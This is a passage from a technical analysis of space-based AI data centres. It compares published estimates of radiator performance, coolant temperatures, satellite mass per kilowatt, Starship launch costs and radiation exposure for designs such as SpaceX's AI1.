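If both faces work equally well, 2,500 square metres of surface is 1,250 square metres of panel. That is 1.25 square metres for each kilowatt of computing, compared with 0.92 for AI1, so most of the apparent gap between 2.5 and 0.9 arises because the first figure counts both faces and the second counts panel area. Temperature explains little of the rest, because with a 25% allowance for other equipment, AI1's radiator would run at about the same temperature as Turyshev's. The remaining difference comes from Turyshev's more pessimistic assumptions about absorbed heat and blocked views of space.

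AI1's radiator is therefore physically reasonable, though it has little margin. It is less than a fifth the size of the solar array because the array itself radiates most of the heat from sunlight.

### Chips between the solar cells and the radiator

Some engineers would drop the separate radiator and build something close to the flat panel described above. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* describes one such design, from a team at the University of Austin. Each panel is about 1.7 metres square and supplies one kilowatt to a thin package of chips at its centre. A full satellite would have about 16,000 of these panels in a strip 2.2 km long, which would unroll from a single Starship.

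The panel is less than 7 mm thick. Solar cells cover the front. Behind them, a 4 mm vacuum gap bridged by a few insulating pillars keeps most of the cells' heat away from the chips. The chips are mounted on a vapour chamber, a flat sealed box 2 mm deep with a little water inside. The water evaporates where the chips heat it, the vapour spreads through the box and condenses on the cooler parts, and a wick draws the liquid back. This carries heat up to a metre without a pump. The back of the box is a 0.25 mm aluminium sheet that radiates the heat into space.

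The designers expect the solar cells to run at 66 °C, the chips at 41 °C and the radiating back at 35 °C. The back can stay this cool because it sheds only the chips' 367 watts per square metre plus a limited amount of heat leaking from the cells and infrared from Earth. They allow only 12 watts per square metre for Earth's infrared, which looks too low. An upright panel at their chosen height of 1,000 km would absorb about 40 watts per square metre, which would make the back around 5 °C warmer than they expect, but the design can tolerate that.

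In this design, the radiator doubles as the frame for the solar cells, so the whole panel weighs 3.1 kg per square metre. The designers calculate 112 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite, which would meet Musk's goal of 100. The chips also run about 45 °C cooler than in a liquid-cooled rack.

But almost every part is custom-made, including the chips, and nobody has flown the whole assembly. The solar cells combine layers of silicon and perovskite, and the designers expect them to reach 27% efficiency when hot. The chips are also spread over a strip two kilometres long. The team thinks this is acceptable for inference, where each group of panels can process one part of a model and pass the result along, but doesn't propose the satellite for training.

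### Why a radiator cannot simply run hot

Emission rises so steeply with temperature that a hot radiator seems the obvious way to save mass. The chips prevent this, because heat flows only from hotter to cooler and each stage of its journey uses up some of the temperature difference. Turyshev writes the chain as a sum:

T_chip = T_radiator + ΔT_package + ΔT_cold plate + ΔT_loop + ΔT_panel

T_chip is the temperature at the transistors, which engineers call the junction temperature. The temperature drops as heat crosses the silicon, the materials that attach it to its metal lid, and another joint into the cold plate, where liquid flows past. The coolant loop adds to the drop, since the liquid warms as it collects heat and cools as it gives heat up. In the radiator, heat has to spread from the tubes across the panel, so the areas between tubes are cooler and emit less.

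Forethought estimates that the coolant is 15 to 25 °C cooler than the chip. It expects chips to slow themselves down at around 83 to 85 °C, so it concludes that the coolant can be no hotter than 40 to 60 °C. The integrated-panel team, using published figures for Nvidia's Rubin chip, has a larger temperature difference between coolant and chip but also a higher maximum chip temperature. Liquid at 45 °C keeps those chips at 85 to 90 °C, and liquid at 60 °C brings them close to their maximum of 105 °C. Both analyses therefore find that the coolant can reach about 60 °C before the chip has to slow down.

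Under that limit, AI1's radiator is acceptable at average power if the satellite keeps it edge-on to the Sun. At a sustained 150 kilowatts it would be too hot, even ignoring the temperature drop inside the panel. SpaceX may intend that peak only for short bursts, or its chips may tolerate warmer coolant. Under the same limit, Turyshev's 77 °C radiator looks hard to achieve with today's chips, and a cooler one would have to be larger and heavier.

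Hot chips also waste electricity. Transistors leak more current as they warm, and chips designed to limit the leakage need a higher voltage. A language model generates text in short pieces called tokens. The integrated-panel team estimates that a chip uses 0.213 joules per token when its coolant is at 45 °C and 0.274 joules, or 29% more, when it is at 60 °C.

The extra energy needed per token cancels the advantage of the hotter radiator. In the team's comparison, raising the temperature from 45 to 60 °C shrinks a two-sided radiator from 41% to 34% of the solar array's area. But each token then takes 29% more energy, so a satellite producing the same number of tokens would need 29% more solar panel and a radiator about 7% larger. The team extrapolated from a single operating point, at 45 °C, so the exact figures need testing. If they are even roughly right, designers have little reason to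 go above 45 °C with ordinary liquid cooling.

According to TechSpot, AI1's coolant is more likely to be ammonia, which the Space Station uses, than water. At 60 °C, ammonia stays liquid only above about 26 times atmospheric pressure, so a warm ammonia loop needs strong pipes.

A heat pump could break the link between chip and radiator temperatures. Like a refrigerator, it would take heat from coolant at 40 °C and deliver it to a radiator at 80 °C. The least power it can use, by the laws of thermodynamics, is

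W = Q(T_hot − T_cold)/T_cold

with temperatures in kelvin. For 120 kilowatts of heat this comes to 15 kilowatts, which the radiator must also shed. By Forethought's figures the radiator would shrink from 139 to 91 square metres, a saving of 48. But at AI1's 250 watts per square metre, the pump would need 61 square metres of extra solar panel. A pump half as efficient as the ideal would save 37 square metres of radiator and require 123 of solar panel. It would also add mass and moving parts to a machine that nobody can repair. Forethought looked at heat pumps briefly and judged them more trouble than they are worth.

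Ordinary circulation pumps, by contrast, need very little power. If water warms by 10 °C as it passes the chips, a 120-kilowatt satellite must circulate about 2.9 kg of it per second. Assuming a pressure drop of one atmosphere and a pump that is 50% efficient, this takes around 600 watts, or 0.5% of the power used for computing. Forethought reports that Google and Meta, among the best on the ground, spend 7 to 10% of their electricity on cooling, so SpaceX's advertised tenfold cut is believable. Holding the coolant at a more even temperature quickly increases the power needed, though. Halving the 10 °C rise doubles the flow, and because faster flow meets more resistance, the pump's power more than doubles.

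### Existing radiators and the ones on paper

Radiators already in orbit perform far worse than the ones in these designs. Forethought estimates that those on the International Space Station radiate about 13 watts per kilogram. Tom's Hardware, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the Station's main external cooling system radiates roughly 70 kilowatts over 422 square metres, or 166 watts per square metre. Together, these figures imply a radiator mass of about 13 kg per square metre.

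Forethought expects new radiators to shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would be 13 to 28 times as much as the Station's. About half of this improvement, on a logarithmic scale, would come from shedding four to five times as much heat per square metre. That part is credible because the Station's cooling system serves living quarters and, according to Forethought, the ammonia leaves its radiators at about −40 °C, whereas a computer can use a hotter radiator, at 20 to 40 °C.

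The other half comes from making each square metre about four to five times lighter, and the evidence for this is much weaker. Forethought assumes a carbon-fibre panel weighing 2.4 kg per square metre in its conservative case and 1.6 kg in its better one, roughly the same as plain carbon-fibre sheets 1.5 mm and 1 mm thick. Forethought then adds 50% for pumps, pipes and coolant loops, but makes no separate allowance for hinges or debris shielding.

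The best evidence for lighter radiators comes from carbon-composite ones that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center built and tested on the ground. Forethought reports that they shed about seven times as much heat per kilogram as conventional metal fins, and infers about 90 watts per kilogram for a complete system. That figure is seven times the International Space Station's 13 watts per kilogram, so it assumes that pumps, hoses and hinges become seven times lighter along with the fins. NASA's tests didn't show this. They make a light panel plausible but don't establish the mass of a complete cooling system.

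| Radiator | Status | Heat shed per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | In orbit | 13 W |
| NASA carbon composite, scaled up by Forethought | Panels tested on the ground | About 90 W |
| Turyshev's base case | Calculation | 100 W |
| Integrated panel, including its structure | Design | About 150 W |
| Forethought's two cases | Calculation | 175 to 360 W |
| Bargatin and colleagues | Preliminary design | About 400 W |

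The last figure comes from a radiator measuring 2 by 3 metres that weighs about 5 kg and radiates 2 kilowatts with the electronics at about 80 °C. Bargatin and colleagues would pump water through thin aluminium tubes with graphite fins. A panel of that size at a uniform temperature could radiate 2 kilowatts even below freezing, so they evidently allowed for large temperature drops between the chips and the fins.

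Whether AI1's published mass is believable depends on these differences. At Forethought's 2.4 to 3.6 kg per square metre, including pipes and pumps, 110 square metres of radiator would weigh 260 to 400 kg, up to about a quarter of a satellite of 1.7 to 2.1 tonnes. Turyshev assumes 5 kg per square metre of emitting surface, or 10 kg per square metre of two-sided panel. AI1's radiator would then weigh 1,100 kg, more than half the satellite's mass. With Station-type radiators, the cooling system alone would weigh about 9 tonnes. SpaceX can reach 70 kilowatts per tonne only if its radiators are much closer to Forethought's assumptions than to Turyshev's. It has a strong reason to cut mass and may well succeed, but the radiators it would need have never flown.

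The AI satellites flown so far provide little evidence about how large radiators would perform. None of the studies discussed here uses temperatures measured on Starcloud-1, and even a complete record would be of limited help, because the satellite's single H100 chip needs only about 1.1 square metres of panel at 20 °C. A useful test would be to run tens of kilowatts of chips continuously for months and publish the temperatures of the chips, coolant and panel, along with the mass of the cooling system.

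### Ageing and punctures

A radiator also has to keep working for about five years, while sunlight, oxygen and debris damage it.

White paint darkens as it ages. If the fraction of sunlight it absorbs rose from 0.09 to 0.20, a panel facing the Sun would take in about 160 more watts per square metre, which is a quarter of Forethought's net figure at 20 °C. A panel kept edge-on to the Sun would take in at most about 23 more watts per square metre, which is another reason to point it that way. Emissivity can also fall. Turyshev uses a range of 0.80 to 0.95 to cover different surfaces and their wear, and a drop from 0.92 to 0.80 would cut emission by 13%.

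In low orbits, atomic oxygen also erodes plastics. Ultraviolet light splits oxygen molecules in the thin upper atmosphere into single atoms, which strike a satellite at nearly 8 km per second. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* lists cable insulation and the flexible backing of solar arrays among the parts that need protection. The resin in an uncoated carbon-fibre radiator would presumably need it too. Small defects in a coating let the oxygen through, and vapours from the satellite's own materials can settle on its surfaces and change how they absorb and emit radiation. Designers therefore need results from samples exposed in orbit, not just laboratory values for fresh paint.

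Debris and micrometeoroids are more dangerous, because a single hole can drain a coolant loop. Turyshev treats punctures as random events, so the chance of having none is

P₀ = exp(−φAT)

where φ is the number of punctures per square metre per year, A is the exposed area and T is the time in years. The exponential makes large radiators much more vulnerable than small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a radiator of AI1's size has a 90% chance of lasting five years without a hole. A radiator of 1,250 square metres, enough for Turyshev's one-megawatt satellite, would then have only a 30% chance.

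If a 25 kg computing module that draws 5 kilowatts loses its coolant, it warms by about 0.4 °C per second and uses up a 25 °C temperature margin in about a minute. The satellite has to cut the module's power within seconds, which may not leave enough time to move its work to another computer.

Engineers can limit the damage by dividing the radiator into sections with valves between them, so that a hole disables only one section. SpaceX has given AI1 spare pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids. These measures all add mass, which is partly why Turyshev's radiators are so much heavier than Forethought's.

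The integrated panels avoid most of the problem because each one is sealed separately. At the puncture rate assumed above, a satellite with 45,000 square metres of them would have about 43 punctures in five years. If each puncture disabled one panel, the satellite would lose 0.3% of its computing. Thin aluminium would let through smaller particles than a shielded radiator does, so the real loss would be higher, but even ten times as many holes would reduce computing by less than 3%.

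## Mass, launch price and total cost

The cost of launching a kilowatt of computing is the satellite's mass per kilowatt multiplied by the cost of launching a kilogram. Published masses per kilowatt differ by a factor of about five and launch costs per kilogram by a factor of 30, so the launch cost ranges from $500 to $73,500 per kilowatt.

| Launch, per kg | 1 kW at 10 kg/kW | 1 kW at 49 kg/kW |
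|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $15,000 | $73,500 |
| $200 | $2,000 | $9,800 |
| $50 | $500 | $2,450 |

The 10 kg is Musk's figure, and the 49 kg comes from Turyshev's example of a satellite cluster. The $1,500 is Forethought's estimate for today, and the $200 is the forecast by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues for about 2035. The $50 is roughly what Forethought expects from a Starship whose two stages each fly 25 times.

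Forethought budgets $25,600 per kilowatt for the chips and other computing hardware. At $1,500 per kg, launching the heavier satellite would cost almost three times as much as the computers inside it. At $50 per kg, it would cost about a tenth as much as the computers, and using the wrong mass would change the launch cost by less than $2,000 per kilowatt. Mass therefore matters most while launches are expensive, but each kilogram also adds manufacturing cost, which doesn't fall when rockets improve.

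### What a kilowatt of satellite weighs

Turyshev divides the satellite into a solar array, a battery, a radiator and everything else, which the model calls fixed mass. In the base case the array weighs

(1,000 × 1.25 × 1.058) / (0.92 × 0.85 × 100) = 16.9 kg per kilowatt

The calculation starts with the 1,000 watts that reach the computers. The satellite needs 25% more than that for converters, pumps, thrusters and lasers, and another 5.8% to make up for time in shadow. Wiring and power conversion deliver 92% of the array's power, and after years of wear the array produces 85% of its original output. Each kilogram of new array supplies 100 watts, near the middle of the range of 30 to 165 watts per kilogram that Turyshev takes from a NASA survey of spacecraft.

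The base case includes no battery mass, on the assumption that a dawn-dusk orbit has no darkness. This is optimistic, since a satellite there can spend up to about 20 minutes of each orbit in Earth's shadow near the solstice. By Turyshev's battery formula, running the computers through the longest shadows would add 2.5 to 4.3 kg of battery per kilowatt. An operator could avoid most of this mass by idling the chips during those minutes.

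The radiator adds 12.5 kg per kilowatt, which brings the three parts to 29.4 kg. Fixed mass adds another 5 to 30 kg, for a total of 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. The largest part of the fixed mass is the packaging around the computers, including cold plates and local power supplies, at 3 to 12 kg. The structure and its hinges add 2 to 6 kg, and thrusters and propellant add 0.8 to 4 kg. The example cluster has 20 computing satellites of 100 kilowatts each. Each satellite has 1.5 tonnes of fixed mass, and the cluster shares 10 tonnes of equipment for communicating with the ground and running the network. This gives 20 kg of fixed mass per kilowatt and a total of 49 kg per kilowatt.

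Replacing Turyshev's inputs one at a time with lighter ones shows which inputs account for the gap with Musk's figure. The lighter array and radiator below are the best that Forethought considers.

| Change, added to those above it | Total mass per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Turyshev's example cluster | 49 kg |
| Array supplies 189 watts per kg instead of 100 | 41 kg |
| Radiator sheds 360 watts per kg instead of 100 | 32 kg |
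| Fixed mass of 5 kg instead of 20 | 17 kg |
| No allowance for other equipment or array wear | 14 kg |

With all three lighter parts, the total falls within the 14 to 18 kg per kilowatt that SpaceX's specification implies for AI1. So AI1's mass is possible on these figures, but only if SpaceX achieves all three. A conventional layout with these parts would still exceed Musk's 10 kg per kilowatt, even without the allowances, although the University of Austin team calculates about 9 kg for its integrated panels.

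AI1's own dimensions lead to a similar conclusion. Forethought says the solar array on the latest Starlink, the V3, weighs 554 kg and covers 257 square metres. At the same mass per square metre, AI1's roughly 600 square metres would weigh 1.3 tonnes. The radiator would add 0.26 to 0.4 tonnes on Forethought's assumptions. If the whole satellite weighs 1.7 to 2.1 tonnes, that leaves at most half a tonne for the computers, structure, lasers and thrusters. An ordinary rack of this power on the ground weighs about 1.4 tonnes. Forethought's lighter array would leave 0.6 to 1.1 tonnes, which could be enough if Nvidia succeeds in cutting the rack to a third of its mass.

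Mass per kilowatt is uncertain even for satellites already in orbit. Van Berkel gives the Starlink V3's solar power as 100 kilowatts, while Forethought gives 50 from almost the same panel area. The satellite's mass is 2,000 kg, which works out to either 20 or 40 kg per kilowatt. Van Berkel assumes 400 watts per square metre, which would require cells with about 30% efficiency. SpaceX uses cheap silicon cells, which couldn't exceed 300 watts per square metre at 22% efficiency, so Forethought's figure is more likely to be right.

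### Cheap cells that wear out

Radiation damages solar cells, so a new array has to produce more power than the computers need. Forethought assumes that silicon cells lose 8% of their output each year. At that rate, and with sunlight 95% of the time, supplying a constant kilowatt at the end of a five-year life takes 1,597 watts of new array. An array like the Starlink V3's supplies 91 watts per kg, so it would weigh 17.6 kg. The lighter design, with cells stripped of unnecessary material and packed more tightly, would weigh 8.4 kg.

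The 17.6 kg figure is close to Turyshev's 16.9 kg, but partly by coincidence, because Forethought allows much more for wear and nothing for pumps and other equipment. With both allowances, the Starlink-type array would weigh 22 kg per kilowatt of computing.

The 8% figure is uncertain. Forethought cites measurements by Lupo and colleagues on small satellites at about 500 km, whose silicon cells had very little protective glass and lost 10 to 15% in six months. An average of 8% a year is consistent with this only if the damage slows after the first months or thicker glass prevents much of it.

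Traditional space-grade cells last far longer than silicon ones. Those on China's Gaofen-3 satellite degraded by about 1.4% in eight years. But space-grade cells cost $50 to $100 per watt, compared with $0.20 to $0.50 for silicon. Enough of them to supply one kilowatt would cost more than $50,000, at least twice as much as the computers they power. They would make the array about a third lighter, but the 6 kg saved would cut launch costs by only $9,000 at today's prices, or $300 at $50 per kg. Silicon is the better choice for a satellite that will be obsolete in five years.

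Losing 8% of its output a year, AI1's 150-kilowatt array would fall below the computers' 120-kilowatt average in less than three years. This may not matter if chips also fail at the 9% a year that Forethought assumes, because the power needed would then fall slightly faster than the power available. An operator who accepted both losses could leave out the extra solar capacity and save about a third of the array's mass. Forethought mentions this saving but doesn't include it, so its model includes the cost of both the failed chips and the solar power they would have used.

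### Turyshev's break-even rule

Turyshev compares an orbital data centre with the parts of a ground data centre that it would replace, which are the building, electrical equipment and cooling. The chips cost about the same in either place, so the rule leaves them out:

(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_ground

L is the launch price per kilogram, B is the cost of building and testing a kilogram of satellite, and m is the mass per kilowatt. C_link and C_ops are the costs of data links and operations. C_ground is the cost of the ground infrastructure, which Turyshev puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. Before link and operating costs, an operator can pay at most C_ground divided by m per kilogram for launch, building and testing combined.

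| Mass per kilowatt | Ground cost $10,000/kW | Ground cost $20,000/kW | Ground cost $40,000/kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | $1,000 per kg | $2,000 per kg | $4,000 per kg |
| 40 kg | $250 per kg | $500 per kg | $1,000 per kg |
| 49 kg | $204 per kg | $408 per kg | $816 per kg |

Turyshev uses the row for 40 kg per kilowatt. Falcon 9's published price of $74 million for up to 22 tonnes works out at $3,360 per kg, which is far above any figure in that row and doesn't include building the satellite. At Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt, the same launch price would fit within the most generous budget and leave $640 per kg for construction. His case therefore depends heavily on that mass figure.

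Links, operations and satellite losses reduce the budget. At 40 kg per kilowatt, every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on links or operations lowers it by $25 per kg. If an operator loses 10% of its satellites a year for five years, each unit of computing delivered costs 27% more, which cuts the budget from $250–1,000 per kg to about $200–790 per kg.

The rule also leaves out the price of electricity, the main thing an operator saves by going to orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that US data centres spend $570 to $3,000 a year on power for each kilowatt, or $2,850 to $15,000 over a satellite's five-year life. But the rule favours orbit by comparing the full price of a building that may last 20 years with the price of a satellite that lasts five. Counting only a quarter of the building's price and adding five years of electricity gives $5,350 to $25,000 per kilowatt, ignoring interest.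 At 40 kg per kilowatt, the budget becomes about $130 to $630 per kg. The two corrections partly cancel, but together they make orbit look somewhat worse.

### Forethought's cost per gigawatt

Forethought adds up the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years, including chips and electricity.

| Scenario | Five-year cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
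| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, solar and batteries only | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

The model holds computing hardware at $25.6 billion in all six scenarios. It spreads the ground data centre's other construction costs over 20 years and writes off the satellites after five. The cheaper orbital scenarios assume lighter computers and better radiators as well as lower launch costs. Lower launch costs account for about $9 billion of the $13.2 billion saved between the $250 and $100 scenarios.

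Forethought also finds that solar power in space becomes cheaper than off-grid power on the ground at a launch cost of about $250 per kg. A Starlink-type array for one kilowatt costs $1,198 to build, and launching its 17.6 kg at that price costs about $4,400. The total is about the same as the $5,590 that Forethought estimates for solar with gas backup on the ground. This comparison covers only the array. The whole data centre needs a launch cost of $100 per kg to compete, because the operator must also launch the computers, radiator and structure.

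Mass explains little of the disagreement with Turyshev. In the $250 scenario, the radiator sheds 175 watts per kg and makes up 13% of the satellite's mass, which implies a total satellite mass of 44 kg per kilowatt. The same calculation gives 35 kg per kilowatt in the $100 scenario. Both figures fall within Turyshev's range of 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt.

If the $100 scenario used Turyshev's masses and kept the same cost per kilogram, the total would be $35 billion at the lowest mass, $39 billion for the example cluster and $42 billion at the highest mass. The example cluster would then cost more than ground solar with gas backup or a grid connection, but less than ground solar with batteries alone, so a heavier satellite weakens Forethought's case but does not refute it.

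Construction cost is a more serious problem. In the $100 scenario, everything except the computers costs $9,400 per kilowatt. Forethought adds 38% to cover chips that die, and without that the figure is $6,800. Launching 35 kg costs $3,500, which leaves $3,300, or about $95 per kilogram, to build the array, radiator, structure, thrusters and everything else except the computers.

This figure is believable for solar panels if SpaceX can make them as cheaply as Forethought expects, since the Starlink-type array comes to $68 per kg. For a whole spacecraft it looks very low. In the same article, Forethought puts the cost of replacing a satellite in the low millions of dollars. If replacing a 575 kg Starlink costs $2 million, including $0.9 million for launch, construction costs about $2,000 per kg. The figure for an AI satellite is probably lower, because it is mostly panels, while Starlinks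 contain a lot of radio equipment. But every extra $100 per kg adds $4.8 billion per gigawatt to the $100 scenario, and an extra $37 per kg would eliminate its advantage over the cheapest ground data centre.

### Google's learning curve

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues forecast launch prices from SpaceX's past prices. Adjusted for inflation, the price fell from at least $30,000 per kg on Falcon 1, the company's first rocket, to about $1,800 on Falcon Heavy. By then SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes in total. They calculate that the price fell by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubled. Other choices of data give 18 to 24%.

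Cutting the price from $1,800 to $200 at that rate would take almost ten more doublings, or about 370,000 tonnes. If each Starship carries 200 tonnes, SpaceX would have to fly it about 1,800 times by 2035. That averages 180 launches a year, more than the 145 that US site approvals now permit. Launching 104,000 tonnes instead would bring the price down to about $300.

The historical data cover only the first 400 tonnes, and later prices don't support the trend. SpaceX has more than 10,000 Starlinks in orbit, and even the early ones weighed 260 kg, so it has launched at least 2,600 tonnes more. Cumulative mass has therefore doubled almost three times, which at 20% per doubling should have cut the price to about $940 per kg. But Falcon 9 still sells for $3,360 per kg, and even Forethought's figure for today is $1,500. SpaceX's costs may well have fallen faster than its prices, since a company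 with little competition has no need to lower prices, but the curve describes prices, not costs.

The forecast also depends partly on demand from orbital computing itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that launch volumes are unlikely to keep growing this fast unless companies other than SpaceX build large new constellations, and they suggest AI computing as one source of demand. At 40 kg per kilowatt, 370,000 tonnes would be about 9 gigawatts of orbital computing. Operators would have to buy much of that capacity before the price reached $200.

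Dividing the cost of launching a satellite by its solar power and its lifetime gives a figure that can be compared with the cost of power on the ground. A Starlink V2 mini has a mass of 575 kg, supplies an estimated 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. At $200 per kg, launching it costs about $810 per kilowatt per year, which is near the low end of the $570 to $3,000 that US data centres spend on electricity. Older designs cost more, at $1,470 for the first Starlinks and $7,500 for OneWeb's communications satellites.

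This comparison makes orbit look cheaper than it would be, because the 28 kilowatts is the full output of the panels on a satellite that carries no rack of AI chips and no large radiator. At 49 kg per kilowatt, launch would cost $1,960 a year, still within the range for electricity on the ground. The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the satellite, which at $1,000 per kg would add $9,800 a year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that theirs is not a full economic analysis.

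### What reuse is worth

A more direct way to estimate launch costs is to add up the costs of a Starship flight. Starship has a booster, called Super Heavy, and an upper stage, called the ship, which carries cargo to orbit. Forethought assumes that a booster costs $60 million to build and a ship $30 million, and divides each cost by the number of flights that stage makes. It then adds $5 million per flight for fuel, refurbishment and other operations.

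| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost per flight | Cargo | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tonnes | $19 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few reuses. With a booster that lasts ten flights, using each ship just twice would bring the cost to about $173 per kg. Going from 25 flights to 100 saves only another $32 per kg. Propellant and ground operations cost about $13 per kg, however many times SpaceX reuses the hardware.

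Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate a price of $60 per kg or less if each vehicle flies ten times, partly because they assume 200 tonnes of cargo per flight. They also assume, based on Falcon 9, that refurbishment costs about 1% of the vehicle's value per flight. Raising this to 15% increases their estimate for 100 flights from under $15 to $38 per kg. Falcon 9 is a reasonable guide for boosters, since one has flown 33 times and around 15 flights is typical. But SpaceX discards Falcon 9's upper stage, so it has no similar record for Starship's upper stage, the ship. The ship returns from orbit, much faster than a booster comes down, and its underside heats to more than 1,400 °C. Musk has called a reusable heat shield Starship's biggest remaining problem.

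The table also assumes that each rocket carries as much mass as it can lift. On its two orbital flights so far, Starship has carried 26 Starlink V3 satellites, which at van Berkel's 2,000 kg each is 52 tonnes. A $14 million flight with that cargo would cost $270 per kg instead of $93. SpaceX may have been cautious on test flights, but a full load of 30 to 50 AI1s would also be light, at 51 to 107 tonnes, and would cost $130 to $275 per kg. If the cargo bay fills up before the rocket reaches its mass limit, making the satellites lighter saves nothing unless they also fold up smaller. The near-polar dawn-dusk orbit reduces the cargo further, because the rocket gets no help from Earth's rotation.

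### What SpaceX pays and what it charges

All the figures in the reuse table are SpaceX's costs, but the price customers pay also includes its profit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that this profit is as high as 75% of the price, so customers pay up to four times what the launch costs SpaceX. At that margin, their cost figure of $60 per kg would mean a price of just under $250 per kg.

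In Forethought's $100 scenario, a fourfold markup on launch would add about $14 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX could put a gigawatt in orbit for $35 billion, but Starcloud would pay about $49 billion, more than any of the three ground options. Orbital computing could therefore become profitable for SpaceX years before it does for anyone else who depends on Starship.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect competitors such as Blue Origin to force launch margins down. Blue Origin has no reusable upper stage, so it can't yet compete with Starship on cost. Until a competitor can, SpaceX can charge whatever customers will pay, and customers who save money by moving to orbit will pay more than those who don't. Launching its own satellites also costs SpaceX more than the launch itself if they displace paying cargo.

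### Starship's record so far

Starship has made rapid progress in 2026, but SpaceX has not yet shown that it can reuse the whole rocket. The current version first flew on 22 May. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down during the climb and more failed on the way back, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) reports that in July the booster reached its target off Texas but hit the water hard.

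After 13 suborbital tests, Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii* (2026). It also deployed its first Starlinks in orbit, which Forethought's fast scenario required by the end of the year.

On the next flight, in November, the launch tower caught a returning ship for the first time. The ship had flown for about 22 and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX did not recover the booster. Xinhua describes a splashdown at sea, while EconoTimes' *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026) reports that the booster exploded before splashdown.

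Catching the ship was an important step because a ship that lands in the ocean can't fly again. The caught ship won't fly again either, because Musk plans to put it on display (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'*). Starship's sixteenth flight had not taken place by early December (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*).

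No ship has flown twice, so Starship's costs today are closest to the single-use row of Forethought's table. At $95 million a flight, carrying 52 tonnes of cargo costs about $1,800 per kg, roughly the same as Falcon Heavy. The next evidence will be whether a ship flies again, how long SpaceX takes to prepare it, and how many heat-shield tiles need replacing.

### Why published totals differ so much

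Forethought's $100 scenario is 5% cheaper than its cheapest ground data centre, while Turyshev finds that Falcon 9's launch price alone is up to 13.5 times the whole budget for launch and construction. The satellites in the two studies have similar masses, but Forethought assumes a launch cost that SpaceX may reach in a few years, rather than the current customer price that Turyshev uses.

They also count different costs. Forethought includes the computers in both totals, which adds $25.6 billion to each side and brings the ratio closer to one, while Turyshev leaves them out. The table shows how much these choices matter for a single satellite design of 49 kg per kilowatt. It compares that design with Forethought's cheapest ground data centre and includes Forethought's allowance for dead chips. The construction cost of $1,000 per kg is only for illustration.

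| Launch per kg | Construction per kg | Orbit cost ÷ ground cost, without computers | Orbit cost ÷ ground cost, with computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1,000 | 15 | 5.3 |
| $200 | $1,000 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| $100 | $95 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Launch is already cheap in the middle row, but orbit still costs about three times as much as the ground, even with the computers included. Getting close to parity requires satellites to be cheap too.

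The ratio also depends on the ground data centre used for comparison. Without computers and networking, van Berkel's one-gigawatt facility costs roughly $27 to $41 billion to build, while Forethought's cheapest option costs $11.2 billion over five years, including electricity. Much of the difference is because Forethought assumes the building lasts 20 years and counts only a quarter of its cost in each five-year period. Compared with van Berkel's full construction cost, the satellite in the top row would be four to six times as expensive, rather than 15 times.

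## Radiation damage and hardware that cannot be repaired

Forethought's cost model accounts for chips that fail and are never repaired, but it uses a failure rate from a data centre on the ground, where the atmosphere and Earth's magnetic field block nearly all radiation from space. In orbit, radiation causes additional faults.

### How radiation harms a chip

Most of the harmful particles in low orbit are fast protons. Earth's magnetic field traps them in the inner Van Allen belt, which is most intense 3,000 to 4,000 km up, according to Forethought. Satellites in low orbit fly through its lower edge. Cosmic rays, which are protons and heavier atomic nuclei from beyond the solar system, come from every direction.

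A proton crossing a chip knocks electrons loose. In the thin insulating layers inside transistors, some of the positive charge left behind gets trapped. Over years it builds up, changes the voltage at which transistors switch and lets current leak through them when they are off. This damage grows with the total ionising dose, which is measured in rads (one rad is 0.01 joules absorbed per kilogram). Forethought notes that the newest chips tolerate dose better than older ones, because their thinner insulators trap less charge.

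A restart usually fixes a single-event effect, such as a flipped bit or a crash. Latch-up is more dangerous because a single particle opens a path for a large, sustained current that can burn out the chip unless something cuts the power. Smaller transistors once made chips less sensitive to single particles, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that this trend doesn't continue beyond the 5-nanometre generation.

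These faults come in bursts. Earth's magnetic field is weak over the South Atlantic and the belt reaches lower there, so satellites take much of their proton dose in short passes through that region. Energetic protons arrive within about an hour of a solar eruption, according to Forethought, and cause intense bursts of bit flips. A storm would affect many satellites at once, so spares would help little, and operators might have to switch the computers off until it passed.

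### Altitude and shielding

| Orbit | Shielding | Dose in five years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 10 mm aluminium | 250 rad | Forethought |
| 550 km, Sun-synchronous | 10 mm aluminium | 750 rad | Forethought, from Google |
| 600 km, dawn-dusk | 3.5 mm aluminium | 5,000 rad | Turyshev |
| 800 km | 10 mm aluminium | 5,000–10,000 rad | Forethought |
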